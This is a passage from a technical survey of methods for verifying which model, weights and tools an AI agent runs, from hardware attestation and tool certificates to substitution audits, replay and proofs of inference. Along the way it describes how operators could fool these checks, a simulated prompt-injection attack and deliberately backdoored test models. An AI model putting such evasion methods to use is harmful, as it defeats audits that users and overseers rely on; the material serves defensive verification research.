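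Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed that the hardware's protection works and measured only its overhead. They left out the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine. Their results suggest that overhead is no longer a strong reason to run models without protection, but a designer would still need to find out how long a user waits for a fresh attestation verdict.

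### Measuring weights that stay secret

Because hashing a very large weights file for every answer would be slow, the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once, at start-up, and reuses the digest for every answer. The digest covers the base model and an adapter, a set of additional weights that changes how the base model behaves. If the program hashed only the base model, an operator could add a different adapter without changing the digest. For each answer, the evidence ties the digest to the inputs, the system prompt and the output.

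Schnabl and colleagues do not sign the system prompt separately, but including it works here because the prompt is fixed. Reusing the digest also depends on the measured program not changing the weights in memory after hashing them. A verifier has to confirm this by reading the program's code.

Most providers of closed models will not publish their weights for outsiders to hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate paper with a nearly identical title, describes how to attest to weights that stay secret. An open-source server, whose code a verifier can read, measures the weights as it loads them. Separately, an auditor's program runs a benchmark on the same weights in a TEE with a suitable GPU, and a certificate links the weights' digest to the score. The paper's example benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

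A user's app could compare the digest in the certificate with the one in the fresh evidence. A match would show that the model now loaded is the one that got the score, without revealing the weights to anyone outside the provider. The app would still have to rely on the developer for the model's name, because the certificate links the digest only to a test result.

*PAL*M* (2026) extends the approach to other properties of models and their datasets. An earlier system, Laminator, could attest such properties for classifiers but did not scale to large language models. PAL*M adds evidence from the GPU and a way to handle datasets too large for protected memory.

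### A certificate for the agent's tools

An agent's weights rarely change, but it can gain new tools during a task. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a certificate that becomes invalid when the agent's tools change. The certificate extends X.509, the format used for website certificates, with a digest of the agent's tool list, which the paper calls a skills manifest.

Each tool i on the list has four entries: an identifier s_i, a version v_i, a hash h_i and a set of permissions P_i. The issuer puts the list into a fixed order and encoding, so that the same tools always give the same digest, and hashes the result:

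H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(s_1, v_1, h_1, P_1), …, (s_n, v_n, h_n, P_n)}))

When the agent requests access at time t, the verifier computes H(t) from the current list in the same way. It allows access only if H(t) = H_cert. Before and after this comparison, it checks the signatures on the certificate, the limits on what the agent may access, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

The paper's example is a coding agent with a certificate for two tools, code_gen and unit_test. With version numbers and permissions made up for illustration, its list might be:

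- (code_gen, 1.0, h_1, write to the project folder)
- (unit_test, 2.3, h_2, read the project folder)

The agent then installs a browser from a plugin marketplace, which adds a third line:

- (web_browser, 5.1, h_3, read any website)

H(t) no longer equals H_cert, and the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation approves the new list.

The two digests show that something changed but not what. An app would need both lists to tell a user "this agent now has a web browser". The verifier would also refuse access after a harmless bug fix to unit_test, because both the version and the hash would change. For an agent with ten tools that each change weekly, the paper estimates 520 certificate operations a year. It suggests reducing the work with automatic renewal and wildcards such as web_search@^2.0, which accept a range of versions. Both weaken the original guarantee, since a wildcard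 lets some changes through and automatic renewal can remove the human approval.

The checks take very little time. On an Apple M2 computer, hashing a list of ten tools took 5.1 microseconds and a list of a hundred took 51.6. Verifying the chain of certificates took between 66 and 164 microseconds, depending on its length. With logging included, the total was about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call, while a typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In 90 runs of a team of agents with real calls to Claude models, the checks produced no false alarms across 630 tool calls.

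A more elaborate version of the certificate lets an agent prove that its tool list is valid without revealing the whole list. The proof takes about 14 milliseconds to verify. A company might want this when its agents deal with a competitor's. It would be less useful to someone who wants to see what an agent can do, because the app could show only that a valid list exists.

For an open-source tool, h_i is a hash of the source code, so any edit changes it. For a closed tool, the issuer has no code to hash, so it hashes the tool's public description, which gives its name, version, and input and output formats. A company that runs a closed search service could start recording every query or favouring its own products, and H(t) would still equal H_cert as long as the description stayed the same. The paper suggests that rerunning recorded requests could reveal a change in behaviour, but this would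 not detect a service that returns the same answers while also copying the data elsewhere. Changes to an open-source tool can also go undetected if part of its work happens on another company's servers.

The certificate identifies the model by provider, name and version, but doesn't include a digest of its weights. In one test, an agent whose certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the check caught the mismatch. An operator who also changed the reported name would pass this check, though rerunning the declared model might expose the swap. The tool check also depends on honest reporting, because the verifier hashes whatever list it receives. If the agent compiles the list itself, a compromised agent can send the old one. A gateway that carries every tool call is a more reliable source for which tools the agent can reach.

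### Test questions and witnessed conversations

A certificate can list an email tool whose login has expired. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an agent works at the moment someone relies on it. The system is for agents that don't already know each other, and it records each agent's public keys on the Ethereum blockchain.

An agent first obtains credentials from an issuer. The issuer sends a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text from a particular model and that anyone can detect with public information. The issuer then tests each tool the agent declares, runs a benchmark, and puts the score in a signed credential. Later, before working with this agent, another agent checks its credentials and sends it a short task. In the example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the current date with one tool, and hash the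 text with another, all before a deadline. A further check compares hashes of the conversation so far to confirm that both sides have the same version.

The exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or fifty. Roughly half of that time went to blockchain queries and most of the rest to waiting for the language model. Another agent could tolerate this delay before a long job, but a person who had just asked a question would notice it.

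A correct reply shows that whoever holds the agent's key can get a text summarised and use two tools on time, but not which model wrote the summary, since many models could do it. The watermark is better evidence, but the issuer checks it only when issuing the credential. An operator could forward that one prompt to the genuine model, pass, and run a cheaper model from then on. The method also needs a model with a public watermark. Xu and colleagues timed registration, authentication and the live checks, but not the watermark check or a benchmark run.

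*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more common arrangement, in which an operator runs a small program that sends each request to a model company's API. The operator could alter or replace the answers. In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), an identity document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. For a model behind an API, the usual method is a notarized web transcript.

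Browsers and apps protect their connections with an encryption protocol called TLS. To notarize a connection, the agent's program and an independent notary jointly perform the program's side of the protocol. Neither can complete it alone, and only the program can read the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the conversation, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The program can then show a user the model's answer while hiding its password and private instructions. The user's software checks the notary's signature, the server's address, and whether the request follows the format in the identity document.

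An operator who has built a payments agent on Claude can't hash Anthropic's weights, but could produce such a transcript without Anthropic changing anything. It would show that Anthropic's server sent this text in reply to a request for a named Claude model. An operator who had sent the request to another company's cheaper model could not produce it. The transcript would not show which weights generated the text, because the notary can't see anything behind the server's address. Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider's service behaves as specified. If the provider substitutes a model, the transcript will look the same.

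The delay grows with the conversation because each request sends the whole history again. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, while a notarized call took 2.5 seconds for the first message and 6.6 seconds for the 32nd. Sending requests through a TEE that records them is faster, at about 2 seconds, but the user has to trust that hardware with the unencrypted text. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attaches a proof to every decision, with a simple interface where anyone can check that a trade came from the declared agent.

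Their design does not protect against reuse of old transcripts, so an operator could present last month's answer as today's. The operator can also ask the same question many times and disclose only the answer it prefers. Each answer would be genuine, and a user who saw one marked "verified" could not tell that there were others.

The simulated checks in Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure are unsigned. They explain that a signature would have added nothing because no separate party produced the measurements. Their figure of 174 microseconds per request is therefore a poor guide to how long real attestation would take. Nearly all of that time goes to identity checks and logging. Comparing the model and tools takes 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the prompt. The tool check looks only at the names of a tool's module and function, so it would probably miss code edited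 under the same names.

They have also released a software package that works between organisations. The organisation behind an agent signs a token listing the approved model, tools and prompt digest, and every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. The agent's own host writes that report, so a dishonest host can report whatever the receiver expects. The published attack results come from the simulation, not this package.

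| Prototype | What a passed check establishes | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | These weights produced this answer and got this score | The hardware's maker, the measured program and the choice of test |
| Capability-bound certificates (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*) | The reported tool list equals the approved one | Whoever reports the list, and the code behind closed tools |
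| AgentDID (Xu and colleagues) | The key's holder can do a fresh task with certain tools | The operator's word on which model did it |
| VET (Grigor and colleagues) | The provider's server sent this text | The notary, and the provider's word on which weights it ran |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure, released package (Nguyen and Husain) | The host reports the approved model, tools and prompt | The host |

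### From an attested score to a claim about ability

Even if every check passes and an app truthfully displays "this model scored 51% on MMLU", a user who sees only that number cannot tell which method produced it. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the quantized Llama model scored 51.4% in the enclave, or 57.4% excluding the answers that the test program could not interpret. The 16-bit version scored 58.9%, and Schnabl and colleagues cite a published figure of 66.7% for Llama with five worked examples in the prompt. A TEE could sign any of these results. An expert could use the digest of the test code to work out which method was used.

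The system prompt can also affect the result of a safety test. The ToxicChat test began by telling the model to be a helpful assistant, but an operator might tell an agent to play a rude character or to keep customers talking. The inference protocol attaches the same score R to every answer from the same weights, whatever the prompt contains. Signing the system prompt's digest, as in *Trusted Model Environment*, would let a verifier detect that the agent's prompt differs from the test's, if the evaluator had also recorded the test's prompt.

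Quantization raises a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues intend the preparation protocol to let a provider audit the small version of a model and deploy the full one. The signature proves only that one file came from the other, and their experiments leave partly open whether the two behave alike. Among readable MMLU answers, a 4-bit version scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version 57.5%. The versions with 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. A test of this size could miss even a doubling of the rate, because 12 in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Rare failures matter more for an agent that acts on thousands of messages than for a model that answers a few questions.

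Someone also has to choose the benchmark. MMLU tests knowledge of school and professional subjects, and a high score gives little reason to trust an agent with a mailbox. In the audit protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test and keep its questions secret. This prevents the provider from training the model on them, but it also prevents users from judging whether the questions reflect their needs. An overall score can hide important differences. The example credential in *AgentDID* gives an agent 0.785, the average of 0.89 for lateral-thinking puzzles, 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using a simulated web shop, and 0.68 for operating a computer, which is more relevant than the average to someone who wants an agent to manage files.

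None of the three benchmarks in the Llama test involved tools. A model that writes harmless text might still forward a private document if it has an email account and reads a message asking it to. The tool list doesn't show whether the agent would do this, because it lists only what the agent could do. For some tools, it doesn't show even what the agent could do. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* calls tools that run arbitrary code "semantically unbounded", since nobody can say in advance what the code will be. If the coding agent's unit_test tool can run programs with internet access, the agent may be able to fetch web pages without installing web_browser, and the agent's digest will stay the same.

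In one attack simulated by Nguyen and Husain, an agent reads notes that contain a hidden instruction. The system stopped this attack in 51% of trials with no defences and in 52% with every check switched on. The checks made no difference because the attack doesn't change the model, the tools or the system prompt. The model itself made a large difference. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. Two agents with identical and correctly verified tool lists could therefore carry very different risks.

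The issuer in *AgentDID* tests the agent as a whole, which captures more of this risk. But the credential contains no digests of the tested model, prompt and tools. The operator could rewrite the prompt or add a tool after the test, and the old score would still pass verification.

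## Experiments that check which model is answering from its outputs

The prototypes so far require the agent's operator to install protected hardware, publish a tool list or admit a notary. An auditor can still send questions to a service and study the answers without the operator's help. Such an audit could also detect when the model company itself serves something other than the advertised model, which a notarized transcript misses.

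Services sometimes differ from what they advertise, though not always on purpose. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that host the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy in their use of tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that blocked the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone noticed, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

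### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a paper that the browser company Brave has drawn on for its own AI product, state the problem formally. A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x some probability. Let P_spec be the probabilities of the advertised model and P_actual those of the service. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the provider is honest:

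H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

The alternative, H₁, is that the two differ for some prompts. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest providers it flags, and its power is the share of dishonest providers it flags. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5% flags both groups equally often, so its result doesn't help the auditor tell whether a provider is honest.

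A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it sends a share ρ of them to a cheaper model with probabilities P_alt, users receive a mixture:

P_actual(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P_spec(y | x) + ρ · P_alt(y | x)

The smaller ρ is, the closer the mixture comes to the honest service and the more answers an auditor needs. A small ρ can still matter to an agent's user, because one task may take dozens of model calls. With ρ = 0.1 and 50 independent calls, the chance that the advertised model handled all of them is about one in 200.

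A provider might also recognise an auditor's questions, for instance if they come from a well-known benchmark, and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and it undermines any test whose questions the provider can predict.

### What the text alone reveals

Models differ in the text they produce, so one approach is to train a classifier on samples of their output. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four open-weight models from versions of the same models with weights rounded to 8 bits. They collected 11,000 answers from each version and trained four kinds of classifier. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%.

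A classifier can therefore detect a crude swap but not a modest loss of precision. If nobody can tell two versions apart by their text, the user may not be losing much, though the loss can be larger on some tasks than ordinary text would suggest. The 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original, but the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

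Asking the model what it is takes even less effort. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four models and their 8-bit versions, 500 times each. The replies named the model family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of replies about the number of parameters or the precision were right, and the models often refused to answer or made up a figure. Most of these checks failed when a system prompt told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, although some models occasionally contradicted the prompt. The method can also wrongly flag an honest operator who has told the model to use the product's name.

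*Model equality testing*, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares many answers at once. The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. The test then compares how alike the answers are within each set and across the two. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

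Here a and a′ are answers from the service, b and b′ are answers from the trusted copy, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the result to find out how large a value chance could produce.

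Cai and colleagues applied this test to 8-bit versions of Llama models, with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller model, power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Power was higher for the larger model, but it fell to about 0.05, the false-alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version. MMD can also be large between two copies of the same weights, because providers run them with different software.

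Exact comparison fails for the same reason. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services that host Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the models set to always pick the most likely token. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

### What log probabilities add

Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text. These values can reveal small differences between models that the text doesn't show. For example, two versions of a model may both write "the" when one gave it a probability of 62% and the other 55%.

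An auditor with a reference copy can compare these values token by token. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods they studied, and say it can reveal lower precision or a minor change of version. They measured how much the values vary between set-ups running the same model, but not how often the method detects a substitution. The values differed between two types of GPU and between versions of the serving software, so an auditor has to allow for some variation and could miss a subtle substitution.

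The provider also decides whether to return log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, Together.ai returned them only for the chosen token, and Anthropic did not return them. People who use an agent through an app normally see only text.

### API-TAIL: counting answers that surprise the model

The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the answers. Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. One may use a higher temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely words more often, while another may penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. So the test should flag an endpoint, meaning one provider's service for one model, only if no legitimate configuration explains its answers.

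The auditor first scores how surprising each answer is. To do this, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model, feeds it the prompt and the returned answer, and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.1%. At each position t, the model's probabilities also give the average surprise to expect, H_t, and its variance, σ_t². With s_t for the actual surprise, the score of an answer is:

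z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

A typical answer from the claimed model scores near 0. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

Next, the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch by calculating the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeping the one at which they add up to nearly zero. A provider's settings usually shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of the settings' effect, while an answer from another model still stands out.

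Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed under each one, and uses the largest. The thresholds were between 5 and 8 for 200 answers. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and fewer than half of those need to score above 3 for the count to exceed the threshold.

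Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter that serve the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and ordinary answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's defaults. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 0.069. The table gives the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

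| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
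| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.00 or just below | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. With the same calibration, an MMD test and a rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution in short answers. One audit cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

All three weak results involve the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, the test detected nothing. Doubling the requests to 400 did not help, and raising the substituted share to 25% increased power only to 0.07. The test detected the same release from another provider with a power of 0.69, so the cause is probably how the developer's platform serves the model. An old release is also a likely substitute in practice, since a provider may still be running it when the new one comes out.

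Mei and colleagues made the dishonest services themselves by mixing answers from two models, so the results do not show how the test performs against a provider that tries to evade it. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it to audit Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The test also mostly fails to detect lower precision. Endpoints that served Qwen with 4-bit weights passed almost every time, partly because the legitimate configurations include reduced precision. A pass would support labeling the model "Qwen3.8-27B" but not claiming that the service runs it at full precision.

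System prompts are a more serious problem when testing agents. The test flagged one honest endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. Most agents have a long system prompt, so testing an agent through its normal interface would probably produce a false alarm unless the operator disclosed the prompt and the auditor included it in the calibration.

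### Replaying a recorded request

In a replay check, a verifier runs the declared model again on a recorded request. This is complicated because a model can give different answers to the same request. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token. The answers can differ because rounding in the model's calculations varies with the number of requests that a server processes together.

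*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator would have to record for an exact replay: the versions of the model, tokenizer and serving software, the method of computing attention, the precision, the cache state and the rule for grouping requests. *EigenAI* (2026) shows that exact replay is possible when such factors are controlled. Two machines with H100 GPUs gave identical results in 10,000 runs. An older type of GPU gave slightly different numbers, so the verifier needs the same hardware as the provider.

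Commercial services rarely offer this much control, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all. A verifier then has to accept answers that are similar but not identical. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou measured this similarity by comparing 15,120 pairs of answers from nine models from seven providers. The prompts came from six types of task, and all the answers were generated at temperature 0. Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions each, which would take 9,000 requests across the nine models, but reports 5,400, which matches 60 prompts.

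The main measure is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. One extra word near the start can lower this share sharply because it shifts every character after it. On average, two answers from the same model matched at 54% of positions, and answers from different models matched at 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched each other at 99% of positions, but Kimi K2.5's matched at only 17%, not far above the average for different models.

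A match threshold of 14.6% best separated same-model pairs from different-model pairs. Even at that threshold, the share of same-model pairs that failed and the share of different-model pairs that passed added up to about 43%. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model produced an answer, at least for a mixed group of models like this one.

### What a run of passed checks establishes

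Zhou gets more from the method by repeating it. Suppose that a service would fail the check on a share ε of all prompts. The chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is large, a clean run of n passes is very unlikely. Zhou's bound gives the largest ε for which a clean run would still have a probability of at least α:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≥ α, so ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 100, ε is at most about 0.03, so after 100 passes in a row, a verifier could say with 95% confidence that the service would fail the check on no more than 3% of requests. This bound holds only under conditions that a real audit may not meet.

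The most important condition is that the checks look like ordinary requests, because the proof assumes they are random draws from the same prompts that users send. A provider that recognises the checks can answer them with the declared model and answer users with a cheaper one. It would pass all 100 checks, or any larger number of the same kind, even if the true share of failures among users were as high as 100%.

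A verifier could instead pick requests at random after the provider has answered them, when the provider can no longer treat them differently. But the verifier would need the exact input, including any hidden text, and would have to read some users' private conversations.

The bound also assumes that every check passes. An honest service that randomly fails 1% of checks has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row, and one that fails 5% has less than a 1% chance. For a model as variable as Kimi K2.5, a test that requires every check to pass would reject nearly every honest provider. A verifier can allow some failures, but then the bound is looser.

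With a pass threshold of 14.6%, two answers can differ in most positions and still pass, so the bound does not rule out a close relative of the declared model. Zhou did test altered models, made by training hidden backdoors into three open-weight models, and ten prompts were enough to detect about 99% of them. But their answers matched the originals' at only 6% of positions on average, less than unrelated models matched each other in the larger study, so they were probably much easier to detect than an 8-bit copy would be.

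For a closed model, the verifier usually has to replay the request through the provider's own service. If the provider has replaced the model for all requests, both the original answer and the replay come from the substitute, so they match.

Agents are harder to check because a web search may return different results an hour later. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a protocol that feeds the recorded result into the replay instead of repeating the search. The replay can then show that the model's answer fits the recorded result, but not that the search returned it, so an operator could invent a search result and still pass.

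### Seeded tokens and activation fingerprints

Replay becomes much more precise if the provider and the verifier share the random numbers used to pick tokens. Software produces these from a starting number called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. For each token i, the model computes a score ℓ_i, and the software adds random noise g_i, scaled by the temperature T:

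z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

The token with the highest z_i becomes the next token in the answer. A verifier with the same weights and seed can recompute these values for the provider's answer and measure the difference between the highest value and the value of the provider's token. The difference is zero if the provider's token also has the highest value in the verifier's calculation. If the provider's token scores 12.3 and the verifier's best token scores 12.4, rounding is a likely explanation. A difference of 3 or 4 is suspicious, and a series of such differences is strong evidence of a different model or different settings.

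In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, the method separated 4-bit versions of models from the originals almost perfectly. Smaller changes took more text to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For a larger Qwen model, this change was hard to distinguish from the differences between honest runs on two types of GPU.

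The provider does no extra computing, and the verifier can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one. But the verifier needs the weights. The provider also should not choose the seed, because it could try many and keep one that suits it. At temperature 0 the seed doesn't matter, so anyone can already use the method to spot-check providers of open-weight models.

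Other methods compare a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The provider sends a short fingerprint of them, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, and the verifier recomputes it. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that its fingerprints detected changes to the model, the prompt or the precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold did not work for small changes such as quantization. Their method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

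However, a fingerprint does not show that the advertised model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the finished text once through the advertised model, and send the fingerprint from that run. The fingerprint would be correct, and the provider would still save money because reading a text takes less computing than writing it. The seeded method would catch this because it checks the choice of each token.

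### Mathematical proofs that a model produced an answer

A provider can also prove that it computed an answer correctly. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. For each answer y, it then proves that y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r the seed and F the model's computation. A company with a closed model would need a zero-knowledge proof, which also hides the weights.

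*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published in November, describes a system of this kind for open-weight models. The system replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so that rounding cannot vary, and turns the computation into a very large set of equations. Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so the system uses a technique called sumcheck to reduce the claim that they all hold to a few calculations at randomly chosen points. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

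In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, which is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than that system. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof costs about 6.4 cents, is 135 megabytes in size and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

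The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which a provider would have to serve instead of the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number version scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so users might not notice the change. But *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

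FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same month, does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model from its output alone "unreliable", citing the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

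| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the published results | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 44 tokens per second | About 111 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 106–477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Tokens checked by default | All | One |
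| Checks random sampling | Yes | No |

The number of tokens checked matters most for an indicator. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default shows only that the committed model would continue the text with one particular token. If an app showed "answer verified" after a default check, users would probably assume that the proof covered every word. An option checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve gets its speed by processing 24 texts at once. If all of them finish together, a full-length batch takes almost four minutes.

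These figures come from powerful GPUs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that an ordinary processor proved the output of a model with only 0.27 billion parameters at 57 tokens per minute.

A proof about one call to a model leaves out much of what an agent does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider could run the right model and still feed it made-up tool results. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the proof to cover hidden prompts, tool calls, the rules for ending a reply and conversation state across several turns. Its tests used Qwen models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. A proof that a tool's result went into the model unchanged would still not show that the result is true.

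Anyone can compute *Sable*'s commitment for an open-weight model from the published file, but users of a closed model would have to trust the developer's claim about which model the commitment belongs to, as they would with a digest.

### A mark on one answer or a grade for the provider

Audits that sample a service can't justify an icon next to an individual answer, because the icon implies that someone checked that answer. If API-TAIL correctly flags a provider that substitutes another model on 10% of requests, nine in ten of the provider's answers still came from the advertised model. If a provider passes, any particular answer may still have come from a different model. The result belongs on a page about the provider, with a date and a description of the test, such as "200 requests in early December, no sign of substitution".

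An auditor grading a provider should repeat a failed test before publishing a bad grade, because the failure may be a false alarm. Suppose that 5 of 100 endpoints substitute 10% of their requests, and the auditor uses a test with a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, the test would flag between three and four dishonest endpoints and almost five honest ones. Most of the honest endpoints that Mei and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates well below 1%, so the test might flag fewer honest endpoints in practice.

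| Method | What it requires | What an interface could show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Nothing | Nothing reliable |
| API-TAIL | The weights | A dated grade for the provider |
| Replay of sampled requests | The same model version and exact inputs | A dated limit on the share of failures |
| Seeded token replay | The weights and a shared seed | A mark on a long answer, after the replay |
| Activation fingerprint | The weights and the provider's fingerprint | A mark that the model processed the text |
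| Proof of inference | A proof and a trusted commitment | A mark on one answer, after a delay |

Seeded replay could support a mark on a single answer if the answer is long enough. A 20-token tool call is too short, so the verifier would have to combine several calls, and the mark would then describe the session. Users would also see the mark only after someone had rerun the answer.

A proof works for an answer of any length, but the expense and checking time add up over an agent's many calls. At *Sable*'s prices, a task with 50 calls of 4,096 tokens each would cost $3.20 to prove and take about 16 minutes to check on one processor core. A provider might reasonably prove only the calls that matter most, such as the one that approves a payment. Measuring the weights in a TEE also ties evidence to a single answer and slows the model far less, but the user has to trust the hardware.

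Outsiders can't use most of these methods when the weights are secret. Someone who wants to know whether Claude or GPT wrote an answer can't run API-TAIL or a seeded replay, and replaying the prompt through the developer's service would not reveal a substitute model that the developer serves to everyone. An app could justifiably mark such an answer as verified only if the developer supplied a proof or hardware evidence with it.

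## Evidence about the state of an agent's memory

Two people can ask the same agent the same question and get different answers because it has stored different notes about each of them. Checking the weights or the tool list would give the same result for both.

Many of these notes are not in the user's own words. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 finds memories related to the latest messages and shows both to a language model, which writes new memories. In one test run, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Because the model uses old memories to write new ones, an error or a secret can spread from one memory to another.

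### The store, the retrieved entries and the full context

The stored memory is everything in the database that the agent could retrieve. When a question arrives, a search program picks a few entries, usually those closest in meaning to the question. The full context is all the text the model then receives, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, recent messages and the retrieved entries.

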